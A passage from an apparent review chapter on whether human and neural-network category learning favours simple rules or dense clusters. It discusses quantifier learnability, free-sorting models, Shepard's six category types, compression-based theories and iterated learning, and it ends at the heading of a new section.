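Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose measuring ease of learning directly, without choosing a description language. They suggest that meanings have the same order, from easy to hard, for all sufficiently general learners.

Most of their evidence concerns *quantifiers*, words and phrases such as "most" and "at least four". If at least four people like hiking, then at least four people like going outdoors. A quantifier is *monotone* if it always supports this step to a more general description, or always supports the opposite step. "At least six or at most two" is not monotone. Linguists have proposed that single-word quantifiers in all languages are monotone. In an early experiment, neural networks learned "at least four" and "at most three" faster than "at least six or at most two". That comparison can't separate ease of learning from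 simplicity, because the third phrase is also the longest.

A later study tested a wide range of quantifiers and found that the more monotone ones were easier to learn. The order of difficulty was largely the same in LSTM networks, which read their input one step at a time, and in transformer networks, the design behind current language models. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik then found that ease of learning was much more closely related to how monotone a quantifier was than the length of its shortest logical formula was. Formula length added very little once they had taken ease of learning into account.

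Measuring ease of learning does not really avoid choosing a language, though. Yang and colleagues describe the *prequential code*, in which a learner predicts each new label from the ones before it. Encoding each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the learner gave to the correct label. Nobody states the rule, but a learner that picks it up quickly uses fewer bits in total. The number of extra bits, compared with predicting every label after training, serves as the length of the rule. In experiments with two collections of small photographs, this length correlated above 0.9 with how much worse the networks did on new pictures than on their training pictures.

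Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik measure ease of learning as the area under the curve of a network's errors during training. This area is close to a description length, except that it depends on the choice of learner instead of the choice of description language. Whether that makes it less arbitrary depends on how much different learners agree about which categories are easy to learn.

Two kinds of neural network are a narrow sample, since both learn by gradually reducing their errors and may share a bias toward simple functions. Adults who learn invented quantifiers also find the monotone ones easier, but they already speak languages that have many of them. Comparisons between more dissimilar learners show less agreement. Endress cites experiments in which people learned repetition patterns in vowels but not in consonants, while rats learned both equally well. In the number game, people and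 language models drew different conclusions from the numbers 15, 39 and 35.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik accept that their claim is false without restrictions. For any learner that finds green easier than grue, we can build one with the opposite preference by adding a device that swaps green and blue in its input after time t. They therefore limit the claim to sufficiently natural sets of meanings and leave defining these to future work. If "natural" sets turn out to be those on which learners agree, the claim will be true by definition. It would be more informative to train the same networks on the same quantifiers with the scenes encoded very differently, because a change of encoding is what makes grue easier than green.

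## How people sort things without labels

Psychologists can use *free-sorting* experiments to find out which categories come easily to people. They give each person a stack of unfamiliar drawings to sort into whatever groups seem natural, usually without saying how many groups to make. There are 115,975 ways to group ten drawings and about 10.5 billion ways to group sixteen, so if even a few people independently make the same groups, chance is a poor explanation.

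John Anderson's model of how people sort things without labels relies mainly on probability density, while Emmanuel Pothos and Nick Chater's relies mainly on description length.

### Anderson's rational model

Anderson's *rational model* (1991) takes things one at a time and puts each of them either in an existing group or in a new one. It scores every option by multiplying a prior by a likelihood, and picks the highest score. In the version that Pothos, Perlman and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring category intuitiveness in unconstrained categorization tasks*, compare with other models, the priors are

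P(group k) = c·n_k / (1 − c + c·n)

P(new group) = (1 − c) / (1 − c + c·n).

Here n is the number of things so far, n_k is the number in group k, and c is the *coupling parameter*, the prior chance that any two things belong together. The likelihood is the probability that a member of the group would have the new thing's features. The model estimates each feature's probability from the group's current members and multiplies these probabilities, treating the features as independent within a group. For a measured feature such as length, the factor is a probability density.

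Suppose the first three fruit were yellow and oval, and the model put them in one group. If m of a group's n_k members have a given value of a two-valued feature, a common estimate of the chance that the next member has it is (m + 1)/(n_k + 2). That gives 4/5 for yellow and 1/5 for orange. In a new group, each colour has a chance of 1/2.

| Fourth fruit | c | Score for the old group | Score for a new group |
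|---|---|---|---|
| Orange and oval | 0.5 | 0.75 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 0.12 | 0.25 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.06 |
| Orange and round | 0.5 | 0.75 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.03 | 0.25 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.06 |
| Orange and round | 0.75 | 0.9 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.036 | 0.1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.025 |

With c at 0.5, a fruit that differs in one feature joins the group, and a fruit that differs in both features starts its own. With c at 0.75, both fruits join the group. The number of categories therefore depends heavily on c, which the model takes as given along with the list of features. The prior also favors simplicity, because it makes a new group less likely as the number of things grows. With c at 0.5, the prior probability of a new group is 1/4 after three things and 1/101 after a hundred.

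### Pothos and Chater's simplicity model

The model in Pothos and Chater (2002), *A simplicity principle in unsupervised human categorization*, starts from judgements about which of two pairs of things is more alike. It does not need features or a number of groups to be given in advance. Ten things form 45 pairs, and comparing every pair with every other takes 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 judgements. Each judgement has two possible answers, so listing them all takes 990 bits.

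In the model, a grouping implies that any two members of one group are more alike than any two things from different groups. Two groups of five have 20 pairs inside the groups and 25 pairs across them, so the grouping settles 20 × 25 = 500 of the judgements at once. Stating the grouping takes about 9 bits, because there are 511 ways to divide ten things into two groups. If all 500 implied judgements are correct, the total is 490 + 9 = 499 bits, a saving of 491. If e of the u implied judgements are wrong, the code must also say how many and which ones, at a cost of

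log₂(u + 1) + log₂(number of ways to choose e from u).

This is a two-part code like the one for the rectangle on the grid, and the model predicts that people will choose the grouping with the shortest total code. Only the order of the similarities matters, so stretching the distances unevenly makes no difference as long as it doesn't change which of any two is longer. But someone still has to supply the similarities, which depend on the features people notice and how much weight they give them.

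The model generally favours large groups. For the points 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25 from the discussion of Kleinberg's theorem, there are 378 judgements to record. Dividing the points into two groups of four correctly implies 192 of these judgements, while dividing them into four pairs correctly implies only 96, so the model's preferred grouping is the two groups of four. Once the groups are far enough apart that no implied judgement is wrong, making them tighter or moving them further apart does not shorten the description any further.

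### Free-sorting experiments

Pothos and Chater tested the model on four arrangements of ten points. In the first experiment, people saw the points as dots on paper and drew curves around the groups. In the second, each point became a star-shaped figure on its own sheet, with one coordinate setting the size of its inner part and the other the size of its outer part. In the third, people sorted the same stars as if they were products to be packed into as few types of box as practical. The table shows how many people made exactly the grouping the model predicted.

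| Experiment | People | Two equal groups | One large and one small group | Three groups | Little structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Stars | 28 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Stars to pack | 28 | 7 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| Bits saved by the best grouping | | 491 | 495 | 383 | 181 |

People hardly agreed on how to sort the items when the best grouping saved few bits. The prediction failed most clearly for the unpacked stars, where the most common answer to the three-group arrangement merged two of the groups.

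In the fourth experiment, 29 people sorted eleven squares filled with circles and then rated how similar each pair was. The model predicted three groups from the average ratings, and 11 people had made exactly those groups. Sorting the figures first may have influenced the ratings, but the model made the same prediction from the physical sizes.

Density can explain these results as well as simplicity can, so they do not show that people minimise description length. Pothos and Chater accept that a mixture of bell curves would probably find the same groups in the first three experiments, since the groups were roughly bell-shaped.

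A later experiment distinguished the models better. Pothos and colleagues asked 169 students to sort nine sets of 16 spider-like drawings, which varied in body length and leg length. The students produced more than 1,100 different groupings. The researchers measured how natural a set's best grouping seemed by counting the people who made the most common one. In the table, *spread* is the greatest distance between two members of the same group, and *separation* is the average distance between group centres.

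| Set | Spread | Separation | People who made the most common grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups | 1.41 | 8.05 | 60 |
| Three groups | 2.24 | 8.48 | 55 |
| Two groups | 2.83 | 10.25 | 32 |
| Two groups, close together | 3.61 | 4.61 | 17 |
| Two groups, spread out | 4.24 | 8.66 | 8 |
| Random | 4.47 | 5.97 | 3 |

Tightness mattered far more than separation. In a regression with all factors on a common scale, spread had a weight of −0.98, separation 0.19 and the number of groups 0.02. Nine sets are very few to estimate four weights from, and because every set had 16 drawings, sets with more groups also had smaller groups. Still, the two groups that were close together produced twice as much agreement as the two spread-out ones, although their centres were only about half as far apart.

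This does not count as a success for density, because spread measures how wide a group is, not how closely its members are packed. Nine points in a three-by-three grid, one step apart, have a spread of 2.83, the same as the two-group set. Four points in a square, also one step apart, have a spread of 1.41, the same as the five-group set. Hartigan's definition gives no reason to prefer the narrower groups. One possible reason is that a narrow group lets someone predict the length of a spider's legs more precisely. Pothos and colleagues suggest another, that people are more certain about what belongs in a narrow group.

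Both models predicted people's agreement poorly. Across the nine sets, the simplicity model's predictions correlated only about 0.2 with it. Dividing the drawings into two groups of eight determines 3,584 of the 7,140 judgements, and dividing them into five small groups determines about half as many, so the model rated the two groups as much more natural. The rational model's correlation was 0.43, but it never produced the five groups in 5,000 random orders of the drawings. With c at 0.42 it broke one of the five groups into single drawings, and with c at 0.43 it put everything in one category. The ratio of the average distance within groups to the average distance between them, which has no adjustable parameters, reached a correlation of 0.83.

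A general preference for fewer categories looks like the wrong kind of simplicity bias for sorting without labels. Pothos and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical version of the simplicity model might do better. MacLellan and colleagues report that their theory, which assumes nested categories, explains people's behaviour in several classic experiments at least as well as Anderson's model does.

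### Sorting by one property

People sometimes ignore groups that could be identified by density. Many philosophers and psychologists have held that natural categories have a *family resemblance*, meaning that members tend to share properties but no single property defines the category. In *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987) ran seven sorting experiments to find out when people build such categories.

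The main set had ten items, each with four two-valued features. One family consisted of 1111 and the four items that differ from it in one feature: 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111. The other consisted of 0000 and its four closest neighbours. Items from different families differ in at least two features, so DBSCAN with a radius of one feature and a minimum of five items recovers both families exactly. People usually sorted by just one feature. Sorting by the first feature misplaces one member of each family, putting 0111 with the zeros and 1000 with the ones.

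Ahn and Medin (1989), in *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting*, proposed that people sort in two stages. They first look for a short rule based on a defining feature and use it to build initial categories. They then place the remaining items by overall similarity.

The task may have encouraged people to sort by a single feature. Medin and colleagues asked for exactly two groups, and the psychologist Gregory Murphy has suggested that American students treat such a request as a test question with one critical feature to find. When the features had three values, and so didn't divide neatly in two, people stopped sorting by one feature but still didn't form family groups. They did so more often when a causal story connected the features.

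Pothos and Close (2008), in *One or two dimensions in spontaneous classification*, tried to predict from the items alone when people would sort by one dimension. They computed the best grouping by each dimension and by both together, and predicted that people would use whichever grouping had the shortest code relative to the ungrouped code. For Medin and colleagues' items, grouping by one feature gives a code 52% as long as the ungrouped one, whereas grouping by all four gives a code 95% as long.

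In their own experiment, Pothos and Close asked forty students to sort 20 drawings of a circle inside a square into as many groups as they liked. Half the students had a set in which either size alone gave a shorter code (58%) than both together (73%). The other half had a set in which both sizes together gave a shorter code (59%) than one alone (74%). Pothos and Close scored each student's grouping against a predicted grouping by the share of pairs of drawings that both groupings put together or both kept apart.

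| Set | Agreement with grouping by square size | By circle size | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension predicted | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Two dimensions predicted | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Both patterns appeared with the same kind of drawing, so people have no fixed preference for one dimension. The correlation between the two sizes was also nearly the same in both sets (0.76), so it cannot have been the cue.

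However, the prediction doesn't follow from description length alone. A code for square size records only which squares are closer in size, so it may be shorter partly because it leaves out the circles. A learner who had to record everything would not save bits by ignoring the circles. The rule "use the dimensions that give the clearest groups" is a sensible but separate assumption about attention.

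An earlier experiment by Gregory Ashby and colleagues, which Pothos and Close reanalyse, gives the best evidence that people need more than density. The items were lines that varied in length and orientation, and they formed two long parallel strips with a gap between them. When the strips ran parallel to one axis, so that a single cut-off on the other axis separated them, people found the two categories. When the strips ran diagonally, nobody learned them without feedback. Rotating the strips doesn't close the gap, and DBSCAN would find both pairs equally easily. What changes is the boundary, which needs one dimension in the first case and a combination of two in the second. This is a preference for simple boundaries, provided that we measure simplicity in the dimensions people naturally perceive. (The REFRESH model offers an account of how people might learn those dimensions.)

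### Dense and sparse categories

Kloos and Sloutsky, in *What's Behind Different Kinds of Kinds*, asked which categories people can learn without instruction. Their answer uses a quantity called *statistical density*, which is the share of the total variation that is relevant to membership:

D = 1 − H_within / H_between.

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to state a thing's features and the relations between pairs of them. H_within covers the members of the category, and H_between covers members and non-members together. Kloos and Sloutsky give a relation half the weight of a feature. If all members are white circles and all non-members are black squares, nothing varies within the category, so H_within is 0 and D is 1.

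Statistical density (D) differs from probability density. Suppose a creature's body parts each come in two equally common colours, and one part's colour determines whether the creature is poisonous. Poisonous creatures have half of the possible colour combinations, so each of those combinations is twice as common among them as among creatures in general, whether creatures have one part or ten. But D falls from 1 with one part to 0.1 with ten, because the other nine parts vary without affecting whether the creature is poisonous.

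People's accuracy fell as D fell. In an experiment by Kloos and Sloutsky, 224 adults studied 16 poisonous creatures and then had to pick out new ones. They scored accuracy as the proportion of members accepted minus the proportion of non-members accepted. When only one part mattered, the score was 0.92 for creatures with one part and 0.19 for creatures with ten. When all ten parts mattered, it was 0.86. Across the 15 combinations tested, D accounted for 88% of the variation in average accuracy.

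In another experiment, 60 adults and 49 children aged four and five learned about imaginary animals called Ziblets. In the dense version all six features distinguished Ziblets from other animals, and in the sparse version only tail length did. Some people saw 16 Ziblets without explanation, while others heard the rule and saw no complete animals. Both age groups learned the dense category better from examples and the sparse one better from the rule. Adults learned some of the sparse category from examples alone, but the children showed no sign of doing so.

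People can strongly prefer one-feature categories and still fail to find the short tails, because in free sorting any feature will do, whereas here the learner had to find the right one among six. A bias towards short rules doesn't help the learner choose the correct one, but if every feature distinguishes the category, any of them will work.

People who learned the dense category did not rely on just one of its features. In a follow-up, Kloos and Sloutsky gave some animals one feature from the other category and showed them briefly (for a fifth of a second to adults). With three of the four features tested, both adults and children usually ignored the odd feature and judged the animal by its other features.

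The finding that sparse categories "need supervision" is also narrow. Supervision here meant hearing the rule, not seeing labelled examples of both kinds. The "unsupervised" learners knew that all 16 animals belonged to one category, so they only had to work out what the animals shared, which is easier than discovering that the category exists.

### Whether unlabelled things move a boundary

*Semi-supervised* learning falls between free sorting and instruction, because the learner sees some examples with labels and others without. A child, for example, may hear someone name one or two dogs and then see hundreds that nobody names. Gibson, Rogers and Zhu (2013), in *Human Semi-Supervised Learning*, note that most real learning is like this, although most experiments provide either all the labels or none.

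If people use density, seeing unlabelled things should shift their category boundaries toward sparse regions. Suppose someone learns that a shape at position 3 on some scale is an A and that one at position 7 is a B. The natural boundary is 5, halfway between them. If most of the unlabelled shapes they then see lie near 2 or 6, with few around 4, the boundary should move to about 4.

Zhu, Rogers and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Perform Semi-Supervised Classification Too*, tested whether unlabelled examples affect where people draw the boundary between two categories. They showed 22 people complex shapes that varied along one dimension. Each person learned one labelled example of each category and then classified many more shapes without feedback. These unlabelled shapes formed two clusters, which lay to the left of the labelled examples for some people and to the right for others. People's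 boundaries began near the midpoint of the labelled examples and then shifted toward the clusters, as a mixture of two bell curves predicts. Their behaviour differed from the mixture model in other respects.

Later results are less consistent. In Rogers, Kalish and colleagues' *Semi-supervised learning is observed in a speeded but not an unspeeded 2D categorization task*, unlabelled items affected people's classifications only when they had to answer quickly. Perhaps people with more time settle on an explicit rule and keep it. That would fit Kloos and Sloutsky's finding that people went by the whole pattern when displays were brief.

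With a single dimension, density and simplicity don't compete. A cut at 4 is as simple as a cut at 5, so unlabelled shapes can move the boundary without making it more complicated. With two dimensions, the gap between clusters may run diagonally or bend, and a learner has to choose between following it and keeping a simple boundary. *Humans Learn Using Manifolds, Reluctantly* (Rogers, Kalish and colleagues, 2010) tested this conflict by arranging unlabelled items along a manifold. People strongly preferred a straight boundary parallel to one of the axes, and followed the shape of the data only under some conditions.

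## How people learn labelled categories

In most experiments on category learning, people see one item at a time, guess whether it is an A or a B, and then hear the right answer. The experimenter has already decided which categories there are, so people only have to learn the boundary between them. Researchers can make that boundary as simple or as complicated as they like and then count people's mistakes.

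### Similarity models as density estimates

Two kinds of model have dominated this field. A *prototype model* compares a new item with the average member of each category. An *exemplar model* compares it with every remembered member and adds up the similarities. In both, similarity usually falls exponentially with distance:

s = e^(−c·d),

where d is the distance and c, the *sensitivity*, sets how fast similarity falls. The predicted chance of answering "A" is A's share of the total similarity.

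Suppose A has members at 1, 2, 9 and 10 on some scale, B has members at 4.5, 5, 6 and 6.5, and c is 1. For a new item at 9.5, the exemplar model gives a total similarity of 1.21 to A and 0.10 to B, so it predicts the answer "A" 93% of the time. The average of each category is 5.5, so the prototype model predicts each answer half the time.

*Categorization as probability density estimation* (Ashby and Alfonso-Reese, 1995) treats the exemplar and prototype models, which look like theories of memory, as ways of estimating a probability density for each category. In the exemplar model, every remembered member adds a small peak at its own position. The area under each peak is 2 when c is 1, so dividing the sum of A's four peaks by 8 gives an estimate of A's density. A category's summed similarity is proportional to its estimated density times its number of members, so comparing the sums amounts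 to applying Bayes's rule. The prototype model assumes that each category has a single peak and estimates only its position.

Ashby and Alfonso-Reese single out consistency as the key property of a density estimator. A consistent estimator approaches the true densities as examples accumulate, so the learner's answers approach those of someone who knows the true densities. An exemplar model can be consistent for almost any categories if its sensitivity rises slowly with the number of examples, whereas a prototype model can be consistent only if the categories have the shape it assumes. An exemplar learner could therefore eventually learn almost any boundary, however irregular, so evidence for a simplicity bias has to come from how quickly people learn different categories.

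### The six types

The classic evidence comes from an experiment by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins, published in 1961. Their items had three features, such as size, colour and shape, each with two possible values, so there were eight possible items. There are 70 ways to put four of the eight in category A and the rest in B. *A boundedly rational model for category learning* explains that only six of these are structurally different, because the others can be made from those six by swapping features or reversing their values.

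| Type | Example of category A | Feature mentions in the shortest formula | Exemplar model's accuracy | Uncertainty, best features | Uncertainty, average features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | large | 1 | 80% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| II | large and dark, or small and light | 4 | 68% | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| III | large and dark, or square and light | 4 | 74% | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| IV | at least two of large, dark and square | 5 | 75% | 2.31 | 2.31 |
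| V | large unless both dark and square, or small, dark and square | 6 | 69% | 2.31 | 2.60 |
| VI | an odd number of large, dark and square | 10 | 61% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Adults learned Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V at about the same speed, and Type VI last. If they had just memorised the eight labels, all six types would have been equally hard. In 2000, the psychologist Jacob Feldman proposed that difficulty follows *Boolean complexity*, the number of feature mentions in the shortest formula that defines the category using only "and", "or" and "not". Listing the four members of a Type I category takes twelve mentions, which can be reduced to one, "large". The list for a Type VI category can be reduced only to ten. Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, accept that logical complexity predicts the adult order.

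The match between formula length and difficulty is looser than it first appears. Feldman shortened the formulas with rules of thumb that don't always find the shortest one. In the table of exact lengths, Type III ties with Type II, and Types III, IV and V differ, although adults find those three about equally hard. The lengths also depend on which operators the language has. If it has "one or the other but not both", Type VI needs only three mentions, fewer than Type III. We might infer that people's mental language lacks that operator, but the simulations that Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe suggest that such inferences are rarely reliable.

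More seriously, the order itself can change. Pape and colleagues review cases in which Type II is harder than Types III, IV and V, giving the order I, IV, III, V, II, VI. This happens when adults learn to categorise colours that differ in hue, saturation and brightness, which are hard to attend to separately. Four rhesus monkeys also found Type II harder than Types III to V, and children aged three, five and eight found it the hardest of the four types they tried.

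Density alone predicts this second order. The accuracy column in the table assumes that each differing feature cuts similarity to a quarter, and that the learner has seen all eight items equally often. Each item in a Type II category differs in a single feature from one item in its own category and two in the other. For Type IV, the average is 1.5 in each category. The exemplar model is therefore more accurate on Type IV, even though Type IV has the longer formula.

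Density doesn't explain why adults sometimes find Type II easy. One explanation is selective attention. Type II depends on only two features, so a learner can ignore the third. If the exemplar model shifts the third feature's weight equally to the other two, its accuracy on Type II rises from 68% to 80%, above its accuracy on Types III to V. Ignoring a feature lowers the model's accuracy on those types, because all three features matter. Exemplar models that learn how much weight to give each feature have reproduced both orders of difficulty.

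Pape and colleagues capture both orders with one measure, the uncertainty that remains about the label once some of the features are known. For Type II, the uncertainty is 1 bit when no features or any single feature is known. When two features are known, it is 0 if they are size and colour and 1 bit for either other pair. Adding the lowest value for each number of known features gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, while adding the averages gives 1 + 1 + 2/3, or about 2.67. Across the category types, the sums of lowest values reproduce the adult order, and the sums of averages reproduce the other order. This makes sense if adults can pick out the most informative features when the features are easy to separate.

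Brain scans fit the attention account. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex compression during concept learning* reports that activity patterns in part of the frontal lobe became more compressible as people learned, and more so for a simple problem than for one of medium complexity.

A review and new experiments by Kurtz and colleagues in 2012 found that even the adult advantage for Type II appears only when the instructions encourage people to look for rules or attend to particular features. Type I is still the easiest and Type VI the hardest in each order, but density and formula length both predict that. A third possibility is that people expect the kinds of category they meet in daily life. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) explores this by training a model on about 10,000 realistic category problems written by a language model, then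 testing it on the six types.

### Complexity with continuous features

Boolean formulas don't extend easily to continuous features such as height, so Fass and Feldman, in *Categorization Under Complexity*, measured complexity with a two-part code. They divided a space with two continuous features into a 4×4 grid and made each category out of four cells. The code describes a category with rectangles. Ten sizes of rectangle are equally likely, and so are all positions for a given size. A 2×2 square has nine possible positions, so describing one takes log₂(10 × 9), or 6.5 bits. The most irregular of their twelve categories took 26.9 bits.

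Fourteen people played a video game in which they had to destroy enemy spaceships and land friendly ones. The ships varied in the height of a tube and the radius of a pod, and each person played one five-minute game for each category. People told the ships apart less well when a category's code was longer, and code length accounted for 38% of the variation in performance across all 168 games. The theory predicted individual answers less well, with correlations between predictions and answers ranging from 0.51 for one of the simpler categories to 0.05 for the most complex.

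The categories differed in number of pieces and length of edge as well as in description length. Four scattered cells can have twice as much edge as a 2×2 block, and someone who judges sizes imprecisely will make mistakes near edges. An exemplar model would also blur small scattered pieces into their surroundings. All three properties tend to rise together, so this experiment can't show which of them made the categories hard.

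Feldman's recent experiments separate some of these factors. In *Simplicity and complexity of probabilistically defined concepts* (2026), people learned categories in an unfamiliar space with two continuous features. Each category was a Gaussian mixture with several components. Feldman kept the number of components constant and independently varied their relative positions and the categories' *statistical separability*, which is how well the best possible classifier could tell the categories apart, given their overlap. The positions strongly affected learning regardless of separability.

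Feldman explains the effect with *compressive complexity*. A category is simple if a learner can roughly recover it after discarding some features, and complex if the learner has to combine features. An example is four equally common round clusters with a standard deviation of 1, centred at the corners of a square.

| Layout | Category A | Category B | Best accuracy with both features | Best accuracy with one feature |
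|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | (2, 2) and (2, 8) | (8, 2) and (8, 8) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Crossed | (2, 2) and (8, 8) | (2, 8) and (8, 2) | 99.7% | 50% |

In the first layout, the horizontal feature alone is enough to tell the categories apart. In the second, no single feature helps, although the categories overlap almost as little as in the first. The layouts are continuous versions of Types I and II.

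This is the most direct evidence that overlap doesn't fully explain difficulty. It also shows that complexity isn't just the number of clusters. But the result is still consistent with some learners that rely on density. In the crossed layout, the two nearest neighbours of each A cluster are both B clusters, whereas in the other layout one is an A and one is a B. A learner who smooths the density over a wide area would therefore also find the crossed layout harder.

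Rotating a layout helps tell the explanations apart, as it did with Ashby's parallel strips. Sanborn and colleagues describe experiments that compare *filtration* categories, which people can learn from one feature, with *condensation* categories, which require two. Filtration is easier with separable features, but condensation is easier with integral ones. If the layouts differ only by a rotation, their straight-line distances are the same and can't explain either advantage. Compressive complexity can explain the advantage of filtration, but only if it counts features that people can separate. A learner who directly perceived the sum of the two features would find the crossed layout simple, because that sum is about 4 or 16 for A and about 10 for B.

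### How much complexity people expect

Whether a preference for simple categories helps or hurts a learner depends on how simple the world is. Statisticians describe this as a tradeoff between *bias* and *variance*. A learner with strong assumptions has high bias and may miss real structure (*underfitting*). A flexible learner has high variance because its conclusions change with the accidents of the sample, and it may mistake those accidents for structure (*overfitting*). Briscoe and Feldman (2006), in *Conceptual Complexity and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, place prototype models at the high-bias extreme and exemplar models near the high-variance extreme.

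Thirteen students tried to tell pirate ships from friendly ones by their flags, which varied in the width of a rectangle and the angle of a sword. Each student did five versions of the task, with 150 ships in each, and the pirates formed between one and five separate clusters depending on the version. Accuracy averaged about 80% with two clusters and fell close to chance at the highest numbers of clusters.

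Briscoe and Feldman first fitted each model to the students' answers. With two or three clusters, the exemplar model fitted better because the prototype model put its single peak in the empty space between the clusters. They then fitted the models to the ships and their labels instead. With two or three clusters, the prototype model learned less than the students. With four or five, the exemplar model learned more than the students, which makes it a poor model of people. The students seemed to expect more complexity than a single peak but less than an exemplar model allows.

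The number of clusters is a rough measure of complexity here, because all five versions covered the same total area and used the same number of ships. With five clusters, each was smaller and had only about 15 pirates, so some of the decline may reflect a shortage of examples. Lowering the exemplar model's sensitivity, which merges neighbouring peaks, could also bring its predictions closer to the students' behaviour. In that case, people would be estimating densities but smoothing them heavily.

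A simplicity bias may arise without a separate preference for simple answers. A flexible family of hypotheses includes some that fit the data very well and many that fit badly, so a learner who averages over the whole family, as Bayes's rule requires, rates it lower than one who judges it only by its best member. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* reports that people tend to behave as if they average over the family, even when told to choose whatever fits best.

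Other experiments show that people don't always prefer the simplest structure. Teng, Wenliang and Zhang (2026), in *Human learning of probability distributions is biased toward moderate structural complexity*, studied how people learn a single distribution without labels. In the first of eight experiments, 21 people watched "magic lava stones" land along a line, then reported how many invisible volcanoes had thrown them, where the volcanoes were, and how widely each one scattered its stones. Their reports matched the overall density reasonably well, but they gave two or three volcanoes in 79% of trials and one in only 2%. When the stones came from a single bell curve, people reported more volcanoes as they saw more stones, averaging about three after 70 stones.

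The question about volcanoes may have encouraged people to look for several, but in later experiments they only had to choose the picture that best matched what they had seen. In the last one, 216 people tended to choose a lumpy curve over the true bell curve, although the two fitted the stones about equally well. A prior that favours the fewest clusters would have led them to choose the bell curve. Teng and colleagues explain the results with a model related to Anderson's, but theirs becomes less likely to add a cluster as the number of clusters grows, perhaps to save memory. This discourages large numbers of clusters without favouring a single one.

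Natural categories may require less flexible models than the artificial ones in these experiments. The exemplar model has an advantage over prototypes for complicated artificial categories, but Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, cite a study of 10,000 photographs and more than 500,000 human classifications in which that advantage disappeared. *A Rational Model of Dimension-reduced Human Categorization* (2023) found that a prototype with a single direction of variation predicts how people classify natural images very well, and that further directions add little. This agrees with Feldman's idea that simple categories remain intact when the number of dimensions is reduced, although the directions in this model can combine features and differ between categories.

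### Compression without a rule

Another group of theories penalizes complexity differently. In *rate-distortion theory*, the mathematics of imperfect compression, a learner has a limited number of bits for each item and tries to lose as little information as possible. For example, reporting a coin toss perfectly takes one bit. With an average of half a bit per toss, the best possible code gets 11% of tosses wrong, and with no bits, the receiver has to guess and is wrong half the time.

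Martínez (2024), in *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, considers a world with two features and four equally common clusters. A learner with two bits per item can use four signals, and the best code assigns one to each cluster. The receiver's best guess is then that the item is at the centre of its cluster. Prototypes therefore emerge without being built into the model.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, add labels. Their learner sorts items X into internal concepts C so as to minimize

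I(X;C) + β × (average loss).

Here I(X;C) is the number of bits the concept carries about the item, and β sets how heavily errors count. The loss weights mistakes about the label by α and mistakes about the features by 1 − α. When β is 0, all items share one average concept. When β is very large, each item has its own concept, as in an exemplar model. Intermediate values of β give prototypes with different amounts of detail.

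Imel and Zaslavsky tested the theory on a classic experiment with rocket ships that varied in four two-valued features. With only α and β to adjust, the theory accounted for 93% of the variation in people's answers, slightly less than earlier models did. It also predicted that people would confidently classify a category's most typical member, even if they had never seen it during training.

This theory uses bits to describe items, not the boundaries between categories. A learner who cares only about labels can divide the eight items of any of the six types into two concepts using one bit per item, so the number of bits doesn't explain why Type VI is harder than Type I. The loss on features does distinguish some of the types. If each category has a single concept and we code each feature as 0 or 1, the average squared error is 0.50 for Type I, 0.56 for IV, 0.63 for III, 0.69 for V, and 0.75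 for both II and VI. This is nearly the order that density predicts. To make Type II easy, the learner would again have to give some features more weight than others.

MacLellan and colleagues also use information, but their learner keeps a whole hierarchy of categories. Given a new item x, their program searches the hierarchy for the categories c with the highest *pointwise mutual information*,

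log₂ [P(x|c) / P(x)].

An item that is eight times as common in a category as overall scores 3 bits. For continuous features, the fraction is a ratio of densities, so a high score means "unusually high density" compared with the whole population. The program then combines the predictions of the best categories, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

MacLellan and colleagues report that, in three classic experiments, the theory does at least as well as Anderson's model, an early exemplar model, a model that treats every feature as a separate cue, and a later hierarchical model. It does so without penalizing boundaries that take longer to describe, but its assumptions still limit complexity. The theory treats features as independent within each category, so it can represent a crossed layout only by using more than one category for A. The three experiments include neither the six types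 nor Feldman's mixtures, so they don't show whether the theory needs a further preference for simplicity.

### Categories that pass from person to person

A weak bias can be hard to detect in one learner, but its effect can grow when many people learn from one another. In *iterated learning* experiments, one person learns names for some of the items in a set and then names the whole set. The next person learns from those answers, and so on down a chain. Each learner changes the naming system a little, and over time it drifts towards whatever people find easiest to learn.

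Carr, Smith and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Simplicity and informativeness in semantic category systems* to separate two possible biases. One favours category systems with short descriptions in Fass and Feldman's rectangle code. The other favours informative systems, in which a listener who hears a name can closely guess which item the speaker meant. For example, Cantonese has a separate word for each of the four grandparents, while most English speakers use only two words, which are easier to learn but less precise.

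On an 8×8 grid with four names available, a single category takes about 5 bits to describe, four parallel strips take 36, and four square quadrants take 39. A learner biased towards simplicity would therefore favour using one name for everything, and would slightly prefer strips to quadrants. A learner biased towards informativeness would favour using all four names, with compact categories such as the quadrants. All positions on the grid are equally common, so density gives no reason to draw a boundary in one place rather than another.

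Carr and colleagues simulated chains of learners with a bias towards either simplicity or informativeness and compared them with chains of people. The results strongly favoured simplicity. An earlier study by Carstensen and colleagues found that iterated learning makes categories more informative, and suggested that people have a bias towards informativeness. Carr and colleagues reply that a bias towards simplicity can produce the same result, because simple categories tend to be compact and compact categories are informative. In their account, communication creates the pressure to keep useful distinctions. Earlier iterated-learning experiments support this, since informative languages generally emerged only when people had to communicate with them or the experimenters imitated that need.

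## Which categories neural networks favour

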